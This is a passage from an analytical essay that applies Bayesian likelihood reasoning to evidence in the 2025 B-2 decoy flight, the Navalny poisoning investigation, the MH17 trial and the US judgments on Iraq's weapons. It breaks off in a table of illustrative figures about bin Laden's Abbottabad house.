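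These officials may have believed what they said, since Caine told reporters that only an extremely small number of planners and leaders knew about the decoy. But whether they had been fooled or were knowingly repeating the cover story, their statements did not independently confirm the tracking data, because both came from the same deception.

Trackers were right that the United States was getting ready to bomb Iran, but the decoy misled them about when the attack would come and from where. Bombers that still had to land on Guam, and perhaps continue to Diego Garcia, seemed unlikely to attack that night. In The War Zone's *B-2 Used As Decoy For Iran Strike Mission Is Stuck In Hawaii* (2025), Tyler Rogoway writes that possibly only two B-2s flew west, while the tankers behaved as if they were supporting more. The governor's office on Guam later confirmed that no B-2s had deployed there for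 the operation, according to Isla Public Media (2025).

Nobody outside Iran's government knows how much the decoy influenced Iran. Caine said that Iranian fighters did not take off and that the air defenses apparently never detected the bombers. But Israel had spent more than a week destroying those defenses, and the B-2 is hard to detect on radar, so Iran might have failed to respond even without the decoy.

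### The post from Warsaw, Missouri

However, one resident of Warsaw, a small town in Missouri, posted that night that nine B-2s had just flown over, "headed due east". Hunterbrook reported both this post and the westbound flight. The Pentagon's account gives seven aircraft rather than nine, but it also has them flying east.

The post was more useful than the tracking data for detecting a decoy, even though it was much less detailed and a single resident can easily be wrong. An investigator had to decide whether the westbound group was a plain deployment to Guam or a decoy for an attack from the east. Tankers and radio calls over the Pacific were about equally likely in both cases, so more detail about that group had a likelihood ratio near 1 and did little to distinguish them. Bombers heading east were likely only if there was a second group.

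Suppose, again with invented figures, that a resident would post such a sighting 20% of the time if there was an eastbound group and 4% of the time if there wasn't, since people mistake directions and aircraft turn after takeoff. The likelihood ratio is 5. If the investigator had previously put the chance of an eastbound group at 5%, the post would raise it to 21%. That is too low to report an attack, but high enough to stop treating Guam as the settled destination and to look for more witnesses east of the base.

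### When staging a signal is worth the cost

The table compares the Belgorod jam with the two methods that misled people.

| | Busy pizzerias | Belgorod jam | Westbound B-2s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between the activity and an attack | Several doubtful steps; one small test found no effect | An armored column blocks a road when it moves | Tankers do accompany bombers, but the route did not show the purpose |
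| Normal level | Google compares with a usual day, but the number of false alarms is unknown | Jams are rare at that hour | Known from earlier deployments, which the decoy resembled |
| Corroboration | A nearby bar, measured in the same way | A radar image and a video of the unit | Officials whose statements were not independent |
| Cost of staging | Almost nothing | Low for the jam, high for the armored unit | Bombers, tankers and crews |

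Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, joked in February 2026 about ordering a lot of pizza on random nights "to throw everybody off", The Jerusalem Post reported. Deliveries would not create a false surge, because Google counts phones in the shop. But sending forty soldiers to a Domino's would be hardly any harder, and if the Pentagon did this often, a surge would no longer be evidence of a coming attack.

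A traffic jam is also easy to fake. In 2020 the Berlin artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart holding 99 phones along a street and made Google Maps show the street as congested. The Middlebury team relied on both a jam and a radar image that showed an armored unit the day before. This evidence was hard to fake because Weckert's trick would not have put the unit in the image.

The decoy flight drew on the Air Force's fleet of only 19 B-2s, and one of the decoys made an emergency landing in Honolulu and was still there days later. In Jervis's terms, a flight of real bombers looks like an index, because few actors could produce one. But an actor that can produce one still has reason to use it for deception if it stands to gain more than it gives up. The attack on Iran involved more than 125 aircraft, and surprise protected their crews, so it was reasonable to send a few more bombers and tankers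 as decoys.

Rogoway says the decoy was deliberately designed to use the online open-source community, which normally causes trouble for military planners. The decoy could work only because the trackers knew what a B-2 deployment looked like, and because journalists and governments had learned to take them seriously.

The limit on what a video can prove also applies to flights, which can be staged too. If planners would send decoys west before half of all surprise attacks from the east, seeing a westbound flight could at most double the odds that the bombers were deploying to Guam. As with Kim's boats, even if the signal had been reliable in ordinary months, that record could not rule out a decoy.

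## Phone and travel records: the Navalny poisoning and the MH17 trial

The westbound bombers misled flight trackers because nearly everything the trackers could observe, from the tankers to the radio calls, was part of one American plan. Deception is harder when separate organizations, such as an airline, a phone company and a vehicle registry, each keep their own records of what the same people did. No known footage shows anyone poisoning the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny in August 2020, or the launch of the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014. In both cases, investigators relied largely on phone and travel records to name suspects.

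### From a passenger list to an FSB team

Navalny fell into a coma on 20 August 2020, on a flight from the Siberian city of Tomsk to Moscow. The pilot landed in Omsk, and Navalny was later flown to a hospital in Berlin. A German military laboratory, two other European laboratories and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons all identified a Novichok nerve agent, a type that Soviet scientists had developed. Their tests did not show who had poisoned him. Russia denied involvement, and no country had opened a criminal investigation by 14 December, when the investigative group Bellingcat and three news organizations published their findings. Bellingcat's *FSB Team of Chemical Weapon Experts Implicated in Alexey Navalny Novichok Poisoning* (2020) accuses a secret unit of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service.

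The investigators began with the phone records of two executives at SC Signal, a Moscow institute they had already linked to nerve-agent research. As Bellingcat's *Hunting the Hunters* (2020) explains, they first looked for calls to an institute connected with the GRU, the military intelligence agency they blamed for an earlier Novichok attack in England. They found only one such call, but they also found a surge of calls with FSB numbers in early July 2020, so they turned to the FSB.

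The investigators next examined passenger lists. They guessed that anyone following Navalny would avoid his flight and take another at about the same time. So they looked for people who had flown from Moscow to Novosibirsk on the same day as Navalny or the day before, and who held tickets from Tomsk to Moscow for 20 or 21 August. This led them to "Aleksey Frolov", who had flown out a day before Navalny and booked a return for a day after him, but never boarded the return flight. Someone had bought that ticket together with tickets for Vladimir Panyaev and "Ivan Spiridonov".

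"Frolov" and "Spiridonov" had traveled around Russia for years, yet neither had a taxpayer number, a car or a registered home. Panyaev was using his real name. Somebody had saved his number with "FSB" in front of his name in an app that pools its users' contact lists.

Panyaev's older flights led investigators to a colleague, Aleksey Alexandrov, who was born exactly a year after "Frolov" and whose wife's maiden name was Frolova. Alexandrov had booked no flight to Siberia, but his phone connected to a mast near Navalny's hotel in Novosibirsk on 14 August, and to one in central Tomsk, a short drive from Navalny's hotel there, at 12:48 a.m. on 20 August. Because the airline's records placed "Frolov" in Siberia too, the phone company's records are strong evidence that he and Alexandrov were the same man.

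Alexandrov's calls led to other members of the team. One had registered his car at the address of an FSB special operations center, as had 190 other people. Another phone number had been used to pay for hundreds of parking sessions for a car belonging to Stanislav Makshakov, a military scientist who had worked at Shikhany, where Novichok was developed. Bellingcat concluded from the order and timing of the calls that Makshakov supervised the operation.

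### Why many shared trips count for more than one

A single shared trip is weak evidence that someone was following Navalny. In an invented example, one of a million travelers is following him and always turns up where he goes, while each of the others has a 1% chance of being in the same city on any one of his trips. A match on one trip has a likelihood ratio of 100, but about 10,000 innocent travelers will match too, so the chance that a given match is the follower is only about 1 in 10,000.

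With three trips, only about one innocent traveler will match all of them (1,000,000 × 0.01³), so the chance that a matching traveler is the follower rises to about 50%. With five trips, the expected number of innocent matches is 0.0001, so the follower is almost certainly the only match.

Bellingcat had searched through many passengers, so the itinerary that singled out "Frolov" proves little on its own. The investigators replied that the itinerary was unusual and that fewer people were flying because of the pandemic. The men's earlier trips are a better answer to the objection, because the investigators looked them up only after picking the three men from their travel in August 2020. Panyaev and "Frolov" had gone to Kaliningrad in July 2020 and to Chelyabinsk in April 2017, both times when Navalny was there. Those matches played no part in selecting the men, so they need almost no discount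 for the number of passengers searched.

Bellingcat counted 37 trips between 2017 and 2020 on which members of the team went to the same destinations as Navalny. The figure varies a little between accounts. In an interview reproduced in Hot Air's *Investigator* (2021), lead researcher Christo Grozev mentions 34 flights, and the article adds six trips he found later under other aliases. Bellingcat's *Russian Poet Dmitry Bykov Targeted by Navalny Poisoners* (2021) gives "more than 35".

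The number of matches means little without the number of trips that could have matched. If the officers had made 3,700 trips, each with a 1% chance of matching, about 37 would have matched by coincidence. Eight officers would each have had to make more than a hundred trips a year to reach 3,700. The 2017 figures are more useful because Bellingcat reports that all but one of the team's group trips that year overlapped with Navalny's. According to Meduza's *It's always a choice* (2020), Grozev said the officers often visited cities unrelated to Navalny's travels, particularly in the North Caucasus. This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 figure unless he meant other years or officers traveling alone.

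The one exception in 2017, a trip to Astrakhan, turned out to support the theory. Alexandrov, travelling as "Frolov", and Panyaev flew there on 27 April. Navalny had a ticket for the next morning but could not go because someone had thrown a corrosive liquid in his face. He described the cancelled trip on his blog on 28 April 2017, more than three years before anyone compared it with the officers' flights. The early date matters because investigators who explain away mismatches afterwards can end up with a theory that no evidence could count against.

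Repeated matches rule out coincidence, but not every innocent explanation. Suppose that 50 of the million travelers are campaign workers and reporters who go wherever Navalny goes. They also match every trip, so the follower is one of 51 people, and each has about a 2% chance of being the follower however many trips investigators add. Grozev told his interviewer that there was "statistically zero chance" of a coincidence, which is right but doesn't rule out the aides and reporters. The officers' false identities do more to exclude them, as do the return tickets from Tomsk, which the officers bought minutes after Navalny booked his own. A reporter might have heard his plans from his staff, but would hardly have flown under a false name.

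### Following Navalny or poisoning him

At his year-end press conference three days after the report, President Putin did not deny that FSB officers had followed Navalny. According to Bellingcat's *If it Hadn't Been for the Prompt Work of the Medics* (2020), he said they followed Navalny because he was cooperating with American intelligence, and that the FSB would have finished the job if it had wanted to kill him.

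Officers who were only watching Navalny would have made the same 37 trips as officers who were planning to poison him, so the trips do little to distinguish the two explanations (the likelihood ratio is near 1). Bellingcat argues that a surveillance team would have put more people on Navalny's own flight, but this argument is fairly weak because ordinary watchers also want to avoid being recognized.

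The officers' training is much better evidence. Two of the three men in Tomsk were doctors, and their supervisor was a chemical weapons scientist. If the FSB would send such a team on 2% of surveillance operations and 80% of poisonings (both figures are invented), the likelihood ratio is 40 in favor of poisoning. Other people seem to have done the ordinary surveillance. Footage later leaked to Russian television showed someone following Maria Pevchikh, Navalny's chief investigator, from her Moscow apartment on the morning she left for Novosibirsk.

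The call logs show when the officers communicated, but not what they said. On the evening of 19 August, Navalny went swimming and left his room in Tomsk empty for about two and a half hours. Panyaev had texted Makshakov shortly before. Around 12:30 a.m. Tomsk time, another officer, who was coordinating from Moscow, spoke to Makshakov four times within minutes. At 12:48 a.m., Alexandrov's phone came on for about a second and exchanged a single byte of data with the network. This activity fits a poisoning that night, but a team only doing surveillance might also have been busy on the last night of a trip.

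On 25 August another member of the team, the chemical weapons specialist Konstantin Kudryavtsev, flew to Omsk for less than ten hours. This trip is harder to explain as surveillance because Navalny had already left for Berlin, although his clothes were still in Omsk.

Bellingcat also suspects an earlier attempt in Kaliningrad, where Navalny's wife, Yulia, became suddenly and severely ill on 6 July. That morning Makshakov and two FSB generals had called the head of SC Signal. It was the only time between May and November that one of the generals, Bogdanov, called him. The calls began at 8:30 a.m., and she fell ill on the way to a late lunch, so they cannot have been a reaction to her illness. But she saw no doctor, and no laboratory tested her for poison. Bellingcat concedes that the calls alone cannot be conclusively linked to Navalny, and the evidence for a poisoning in Kaliningrad is far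 weaker than for the one in Tomsk.

### The call to Kudryavtsev

A few hours before the report came out, Navalny phoned members of the team, with his caller ID set to an FSB landline to make them more likely to answer. Most hung up when he gave his own name. He told Kudryavtsev that he was "Maxim Ustinov", an aide to the head of Russia's Security Council, and needed to report on why the operation had failed. Kudryavtsev talked for 49 minutes. He thought Navalny had survived because the plane landed quickly and the medics acted fast, and he described cleaning Navalny's clothes in Omsk, especially the inside of the underpants.

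Navalny supplied much of the information in his questions, including Alexandrov's name and the date of the first trip to Omsk. Kudryavtsev's agreement on these points is weak evidence, since a confused man might agree with a senior official. The details he corrected or volunteered are stronger evidence. When Navalny, deliberately or by mistake, named the wrong officer as having been in Tomsk, Kudryavtsev replied that it had been Osipov, who traveled as "Spiridonov". He also named a colleague who had gone to Omsk with him and gave the phone number of a local officer. Kudryavtsev's phone records showed calls with both men during the trip. He mentioned an earlier operation in Kirov, and travel records show he went there twice in January 2017, when Navalny was attending court hearings.

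Navalny also asked Kudryavtsev a trick question about grey underpants. Kudryavtsev answered that they were blue, though he wasn't sure, and Navalny told Bellingcat that he had been wearing blue ones. This detail should count for less than the phone number, because anyone inventing an answer might have guessed blue, and only Navalny could confirm the color, since Russia had never returned the clothes.

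Kudryavtsev misremembered the date of his second trip to Omsk by about a month, a mistake a forger working from the travel records would have had little reason to include. He had first-hand knowledge only of the clean-up. He had not been in Tomsk and did not know when the poison was applied, so his account of how it was applied depends on what his superiors told him to clean. The Insider, one of Bellingcat's partners, pointed out that the government could try to refute the recording by having him give a public interview, so listeners could compare the voices.

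### Bought records and planted records

Much of this data came from an illegal market. Low-level employees of Russian banks, phone companies and police departments sell records to brokers, and a few hundred euros can buy months of an officer's phone data. The investigation went beyond open sources under PITG's rule that journalists should use only information that is public by design or legally available. GIJN's *Exposing the Navalny Poisoning* notes that the investigation started a public debate about whether journalists should buy personal information.

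Bellingcat acknowledges the "terrifying privacy implications" of the market for such records, but stresses that no police force was investigating an attempted murder in which the Russian state was the suspect. Whether that justifies the purchases is an ethical question and does not affect the records' accuracy. However, anyone unwilling to buy the same records will find it hard to repeat the work.

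A more direct challenge to the evidence is that an intelligence service might have fed false records to the sellers. Bellingcat's main reply is that it compared new purchases with databases leaked years earlier. Nobody in 2020 could alter a copy of a 2013 vehicle register that was already outside the government's control. The investigators found no contradictions, but an old register can confirm only that a man existed, when he was born and where he kept his car, not that he flew to Siberia in 2020.

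Andrey Zakharov, a reporter for the BBC's Russian service, also tested the market itself by buying his own and a relative's phone records. He found them accurate, including the locations. This is a good test because he knew what the records should show, but it covered only two people, neither of them an intelligence officer.

It may also seem suspicious that secret officers' records were for sale. In Deutsche Welle's *Bellingcat on Navalny*, Grozev suggests that the unit was so secret its members could not easily ask other FSB staff to delete their data. That is plausible, but it is only his explanation.

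The best evidence that the records had not been planted came from outside the market where they were bought. A forger who invented flights could not also have made Kudryavtsev answer his phone and describe the clean-up. When Navalny later called the officer in Omsk whose number Kudryavtsev had given him, the man acknowledged receiving the clothes and then refused to say more on an open line. Putin offered a reason for the surveillance rather than calling the travel records fake.

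The same method would be less reliable for finding other victims. Grozev told Meduza that the team might have poisoned other people on trips unrelated to Navalny, and Bellingcat later reported that the team had targeted the poet Dmitry Bykov. An investigator who starts with dozens of trips and looks for anyone who fell ill nearby will find some illnesses by chance. A match would need the same kind of support as in Navalny's case, such as repeated trips or a phone near the victim's hotel.

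### Testing the evidence on MH17

Flight MH17 from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur crashed on 17 July 2014 in an area where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army, killing all 298 people on board. Dutch prosecutors charged four men from the separatist Donetsk People's Republic (DPR): its defense minister, Igor Girkin, and three subordinates, Sergey Dubinskiy, Leonid Kharchenko and Oleg Pulatov. A Dutch court could try them because Ukraine had transferred its jurisdiction (van Oosten and Moerdijk, 2023). None of the four attended the trial, and only Pulatov had lawyers there.

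On 17 November 2022, the District Court of The Hague found beyond reasonable doubt that a Buk, a Russian-made anti-aircraft missile, had hit the plane (*Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing*, 2022). Separatists had brought the launcher from Russia overnight and fired it from a farm field near Pervomaiskyi.

Intercepted phone calls about the launcher were an important part of the case, but they came from the SBU, Ukraine's security service. Ukraine was fighting the men on the recordings, and the SBU had made the first selection of calls. According to the Public Prosecution Service's *Investigation on telecommunications*, an international team dealt with this by listening to other calls on the same lines to judge the incriminating ones in context. Investigators from countries other than Ukraine also chose the great majority of the calls the team analyzed from a much larger set.

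They also asked foreign phone companies for records of international calls, to check whether those companies had logged the same calls. A matching record shows that a call took place between those numbers at that time, but not what anyone said. To verify what was said, the investigators relied on people who recognized their own or others' voices and on forensic tests of the recordings. Pulatov told his lawyers that he recognized his own voice, according to a BBC report cited in Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group's *Intercepted phone calls incriminate MH17 defendants and show extent of Russia's control*.

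The table shows how experts and investigators checked the main evidence.

| Evidence | Where it came from | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepted calls | Ukraine's security service | Foreign phone records, voice recognition, forensic tests |
| Phone-mast data | Ukrainian phone companies and the SBU | Measurements of the network, comparison with the launcher's route |
| Photographs and videos of the launcher | People along the route | Place, time and signs of tampering |
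| Photographs of a smoke trail | A resident of Torez and an unidentified person in Snizhne | Examination of the Torez camera and memory card, landmarks, weather data |
| Changes in the farm field | Satellite images from before and after the crash | A journalist's film of traces of fire |
| Missile fragments | The wreckage and a crew member's body | Comparison with known Buk parts and a test explosion |

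The analysis of the smoke-trail photographs avoided the error that misled investigators at Al-Ahli. Each photograph gave only the direction from the camera to the smoke, but lines drawn in those directions from Torez and Snizhne crossed just west of Pervomaiskyi. Satellite images of a field there from 16, 20 and 21 July showed that a dark patch and wide vehicle tracks had appeared after the first image. On the morning of 17 July, separatists had said on the phone that a Buk was going to "Pervomaiske".

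Phones belonging to the men allegedly moving the launcher connected to masts along the route where bystanders photographed it. According to the Public Prosecution Service, prosecution and defense agreed that mast data alone cannot fix a phone's exact location. The photographs gave more exact locations, and the phone records supported the times of the photographs. A video from Makiivka showed four missiles on the launcher. One was missing when somebody filmed the launcher in Luhansk early the next morning.

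The records were thinnest around the time of the launch. In its closing speech, the Public Prosecution Service (2021) noted that one relevant phone had connected to masts near Pervomaiskyi from 15:48 to 16:31, but that nobody had intercepted any conversations on it. The lack of intercepts might mean that the men had orders to keep quiet or that the SBU had missed their calls, so it is weak evidence of who did what.

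### Allegations of fabrication and deception

Some of the accused said publicly that someone had tampered with the recordings and images, but they did not come to court to argue it. According to the prosecutors, Pulatov's defense accepted that the intercepted calls were authentic. Pulatov claimed that the talk of a Buk was meant to fool the enemy, and that there was either no launcher or one that didn't work.

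A forensic examination can help to answer a charge of tampering, but it cannot test Pulatov's claim that the calls were staged, because a genuine recording may still contain a lie. As with the westbound bombers, the more likely the separatists were to stage such calls, the less the calls could prove. The court rejected Pulatov's explanation because of evidence that staged calls could not have produced, including pieces of a Buk missile lodged in the aircraft.

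The judges thought it inconceivable that anyone could have forged so much evidence of different types so quickly and consistently without leaving a trace. The variety of sources is more convincing than the quantity of evidence. One forger can make a hundred recordings, but a forger at the SBU would have had to make the calls agree with photographs by local residents, the logs of foreign phone companies and marks in a field that a satellite recorded days later.

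A former separatist known as M58 said he had seen the missile launched. Investigators confirmed parts of his account of serving with the DPR using information that had never been public, so he could not have copied those parts from the news. His statements about times and distances varied, so the court gave those details little weight. But it believed his account of the launch and of his comrades' joy turning to horror when they learned they had hit a passenger plane, because people are likely to remember such things.

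### What the court left aside

Pulatov's lawyers argued that the missile had come from near Zaroshchenske, another village. They relied on findings from Almaz-Antey, the Russian state-owned company that makes the Buk. The court recognized the company's expertise but did not treat it as independent, because the company was under sanctions over MH17 and Russian authorities had repeatedly presented forged material about the crash. The court still considered the findings, but it required Almaz-Antey to show its calculations clearly enough for others to reproduce them, which the company failed to do.

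The defense also submitted reports from an American agency. The court gave them almost no weight because they mostly repeated Almaz-Antey's conclusions without new research. It also rejected the suggestion that a Ukrainian Buk had been aiming at an Air India plane, because that plane was out of range at the time.

The judges were selective even about physical evidence, relying on fragments found in bodies or stuck in the wreckage because loose parts on the ground might have come from another weapon. The defense objected that a bow-tie-shaped fragment from a crew member's body weighed only 5.7 grams, whereas such pieces weigh 8.1 grams in an unused warhead. But in a test explosion, some had broken down to 2.5 grams.

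The court could not establish who fired the missile, who gave the order or why. It concluded that the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but held that this did not excuse them, because the separatists had no legal right to shoot down military aircraft either. In *MH17 Rapport* (February 2023), the Joint Investigation Team said that it had exhausted its leads and could not prosecute anyone else for the time being.

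### Three convictions and an acquittal

The court had to determine what each defendant had done, as well as whether the separatists had fired the missile. It convicted Dubinskiy for arranging for the launcher to come and directing its transport, and Kharchenko for escorting it to the field and organizing its guard. Both men had also helped to get it back to Russia.

Girkin's case was harder because no evidence showed that he knew about this particular launcher before it fired. The court convicted him because, as military commander, he had the power to decide whether such a weapon was used and had accepted its use. He had asked Moscow for anti-aircraft weapons, his forces had already shot down other aircraft, and he helped to remove the launcher after the crash. The court sentenced all three to life in prison in their absence.

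Pulatov knew about the launcher and met Kharchenko when it reached Snizhne. Phone records also showed failed calls in both directions that afternoon between him and a number linked to the launcher's crew. The judges acquitted him because nothing proved that he had contributed to the launch or could have overruled Dubinskiy's orders. They called the prosecution's attempt to link him to aircraft spotters "speculative at best".

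His acquittal suggests a similar limit to the Navalny records, which no court has tested in this way. Shared flights and calls are strong evidence that an FSB unit was involved, but much weaker evidence of what any one officer did. They do not show which of the three men in Tomsk, if any, entered Navalny's room.

On 9 July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for shooting down MH17 and for the deaths of everyone on board. ASIL notes that the judges unanimously found that Russia had effective control over the separatist republics. The judgment, *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, also covers abuses in the wider conflict, according to the Council of Europe's *The ECHR holds Russia accountable for widespread abuses of human rights* (2025).

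The Government of the Netherlands' *European Court of Human Rights* (2025) lists three further violations connected with the crash. Russia failed to investigate properly or cooperate with those who did, and it gave the victims' relatives no legal remedy. By continuing to deny any involvement, it also caused the relatives additional suffering, which the court found breached the ban on torture and inhuman treatment.

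## Two intelligence judgments: Iraq's weapons and bin Laden's house

Unlike the MH17 judges, intelligence agencies seldom explain in public why they believed some evidence and set other evidence aside. However, official inquiries and later accounts describe two American judgments in unusual detail. In October 2002 US agencies mistakenly told the government that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. In spring 2011 most of President Obama's advisers correctly thought that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was probably living in a house in Abbottabad, Pakistan.

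The analysts in both cases had spy satellites, informants and intercepted communications that no journalist could have used, so neither is an open-source case. But like the people who watched Kim's boats, they had to infer something they couldn't see from how others behaved around it.

### Tanker trucks at the depots

The 2002 judgment appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate, a paper that sets out the agencies' shared view and notes any dissent. The agencies estimated Iraq's chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons and judged that Iraq had made much of it in the previous year. After the March 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found only chemical munitions left over from before 1991. It concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991 and had not resumed production. In 2005 a presidential commission led by former senator Charles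 Robb and judge Laurence Silberman called the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgments on Iraq's weapons, as the Arms Control Association reported.

The claim about new production relied mainly on satellite pictures of tanker trucks. Iraq had used a distinctive type of tanker when it moved chemical weapons in the late 1980s and during the 1991 Gulf War. In spring 2002 analysts saw signs of such shipments at about 11 sites. The signs included these tankers, unusual security and, at one site, freshly leveled soil. Analysts inferred that chemical weapons were present because of the trucks, and that the army already had them because of the scale of the activity. They then inferred that Iraq had restarted production within the past year.

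The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) calls this "layering", because the analysts built each judgment on the last without carrying the uncertainty forward. Suppose each of the three inferences had a 70% chance of being right if the one before it was right. The chance that all three were right would be about 34% (0.7³), yet the estimate stated flatly that production had begun.

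The first inference was the weakest. Iraq's past use of the tankers suggested that they would probably be present if it was moving chemical weapons, but it did not show how often they visited depots that had none. Tankers can carry water or help fight fires, and an ordinary ammunition depot needs both. If they visited 80% of chemical depots and 40% of ordinary ones in a given month (invented figures), a sighting would have a likelihood ratio of only 2. Analysts could not multiply the ratios for sightings at 11 depots to get 2¹¹, because one army-wide fire precaution could put a tanker at every depot. After the war, imagery analysts re-examined Al Musayyib, one of the most suspicious sites, using inspections and interviews with its former commanders. They concluded that the activity there had been ordinary maintenance and logistics.

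### More pictures, more trucks

More frequent imaging could also explain the apparent rise in activity. Until 2000, American imaging of Iraq mostly supported the aircraft patrolling the no-fly zones. The agencies then shifted their attention to suspected weapons sites and more than doubled their imaging of these sites during 2001 and 2002. They expanded it further in March 2002, the same month analysts began to notice the new truck movements.

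The table uses invented figures to show how this could create an apparent increase without a real one. In both months, a tanker is visible in 10% of the pictures of every site.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Five sites already under observation | 50 pictures, 5 sightings | 100 pictures, 10 sightings |
| Six newly observed sites | No pictures | 120 pictures, 12 sightings |
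| Total sightings | 5 | 22 |
| Sightings per 100 pictures | 10 | 10 |

Sightings more than quadruple although the Iraqis have changed nothing. An analyst who divides by the number of pictures will find the same rate as before. If the rate at the five older sites had doubled to 20%, that would be evidence of a real change. Analysts can't detect a rise at the new sites, because nobody knows what happened there before. Al Musayyib was one of the new sites, since the agencies had not regularly photographed it before March 2002.

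Even the rate can mislead. A tanker that stays parked for a week may appear in one picture under the old schedule and five under the new one, and those five are not independent observations. If analysts request pictures on days when they expect a convoy, the rate will also rise even if there are no more convoys than before.

The commission said that more frequent imaging may have caused at least part of the apparent increase in truck activity, and it faulted the agencies because some analysts had not known about the change. One analyst who had worked on the new collection plan told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that constant feedback let analysts distinguish a change in collection from a change in activity. But two CIA analysts of the region told the committee they had not noticed any increase in collection, and a CIA biological weapons analyst said that greater effort had not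 necessarily produced more information. The increase in imaging is well established, but how much of the apparent increase in truck activity it caused is not. Measuring that would require the number of pictures and sightings at each site before and after March 2002.

### The aluminum tubes

In 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy large numbers of high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to enrich it. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's main nuclear experts, thought the tubes were for artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

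All the agencies accepted that Iraq could have used the tubes in centrifuges. Many analysts treated this as evidence that it meant to, but the tubes could also have gone into rockets. To judge between the two uses, analysts needed to ask how likely Iraq would have been to order these particular tubes for each. The tubes had the same alloy, diameter and wall thickness as those in Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket, which it had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Energy Department considered them too narrow for centrifuges and their walls too thick. A program to make one bomb a year would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 centrifuges of that size, but Iraq was seeking enough tubes for at least 100,000.

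Suppose, using invented figures, that an order for rockets would match the Nasser's dimensions 90% of the time, and an order for centrifuges only 5% of the time. The match then has a likelihood ratio of 18 in favor of rockets. The CIA argued that the rockets were a cover story. If half of all centrifuge orders would have matched because Iraq copied the rocket's dimensions as a disguise, the ratio drops to 1.8. A deception theory can greatly weaken the evidence for rockets, but the match still favors them slightly. The theory also needs separate evidence. The former head of Iraq's enrichment program told investigators after the war that rockets would have been a poor cover, because Iraq had trouble importing goods of any kind.

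The tubes' precision did count against the rocket explanation. Iraq demanded more precise manufacturing than its rockets seemed to need, yet shortly before the war it accepted lower-quality local tubes for the same rockets. The Survey Group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and to engineers' fear of their superiors. But the precision made little sense for centrifuges either, since Iraq would have had to rework the tubes extensively before using them. It was therefore weak evidence for choosing between the two explanations.

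The CIA was more confident because the Army's experts on conventional weapons thought it very unlikely that the tubes were for rockets. Their opinion was weaker support than it appeared, because the Army's two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Nasser 81. In September 2002 a CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. It also tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department. A CIA analyst told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove".

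### When finding nothing counts as proof

Before 1991 Iraq had hidden a nuclear program much larger than analysts expected, and it went on lying to inspectors afterwards. Both inquiries considered it reasonable to begin by suspecting that Iraq still had weapons, and neither found evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments.

The bigger error was in how analysts treated the lack of evidence. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, analysts attributed it to "vigorous" Iraqi deception. In the estimate, the agencies warned that they were probably seeing only part of Iraq's weapons effort. Analysts and collectors assumed that informants who denied that Iraq had weapons were lying or ignorant. United Nations inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no active programs, but many analysts thought Iraq had fooled the inspectors.

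As with the governor's speech, two opposite outcomes cannot both support the same theory, and Bayes' rule shows why. Let *a* be the chance that inspectors find weapons if Iraq has them, and *b* the chance that they report a find if it has none. The two possible results have these likelihood ratios:

finding weapons: a / b

finding nothing: (1 − a) / (1 − b)

If *a* is larger than *b*, the first ratio is above 1 and the second must be below 1.

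Suppose an analyst starts with a 70% probability that Iraq has a weapons stockpile, and inspectors would find a well-hidden stockpile 30% of the time but would never report a false find. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 and lowers the probability to 62%. If Iraq hides things so well that inspectors could never find them, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 70%. Better concealment makes finding nothing less informative, but finding nothing can never raise the probability above 70%.

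An analyst who would become more confident whatever the inspectors found is not using the inspections as a test. In the example, the analyst should expect a 21% chance of moving to 100% confidence and a 79% chance of moving to 62%. Weighted by probability, these average 70%, the starting figure. Anyone who expects to become more confident after either result should already be more confident, or has made a mistake.

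Signs that Iraq was hiding something, unlike a search that found nothing, may be evidence of weapons. But the agencies also had to consider how secretive Iraq would have been without weapons. Analysts read its purchases of equipment through front companies as a sign of weapons work. Iraq used the same methods to import legitimate goods, because the official United Nations process was slow, often refused permission and left less room for corruption. One informant said before the war that Iraq would never admit to having no such weapons, because the admission would be suicidal in the Middle East. If so, Iraq had a reason to seem secretive even without these weapons, and its secrecy was weaker evidence than analysts thought.

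Analysts also reinterpreted reports that should have made them doubt a source. One informant claimed that a castor oil factory could make sarin, a nerve agent. The analysts knew that castor beans yield a different poison, ricin, and took the report to mean that the factory could make both.

The analysts' judgments about different weapons also depended partly on one another. Some chemical weapons analysts doubted that Iraq had large stockpiles, but they set their doubts aside because of reports that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. Nearly all of those reports came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had invented his story, so his false account strengthened both the chemical and the biological judgments.

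### The house in Abbottabad

The CIA found the Abbottabad house by following a man it suspected of having been bin Laden's courier. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014), he had told someone by phone that he was "with the same people as before". The house had high walls and no telephone line, and its residents burned their rubbish. A man walked in the yard but never left, and the CIA could not identify him.

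Friedman and Zeckhauser note that much of the evidence also fitted other explanations. The house might have belonged to another prominent terrorist, a drug dealer or a wealthy recluse. The table combines the last two into a single hypothesis, and all its figures are illustrative.

| | Bin Laden | Another senior terrorist | A drug dealer or rich recluse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability once the CIA has traced the courier | 30% | 30% | 40% |
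| Chance of high walls, burned rubbish and no telephone line | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Chance of a man who walks in the yard but never leaves | 60% | 30% | 10% |
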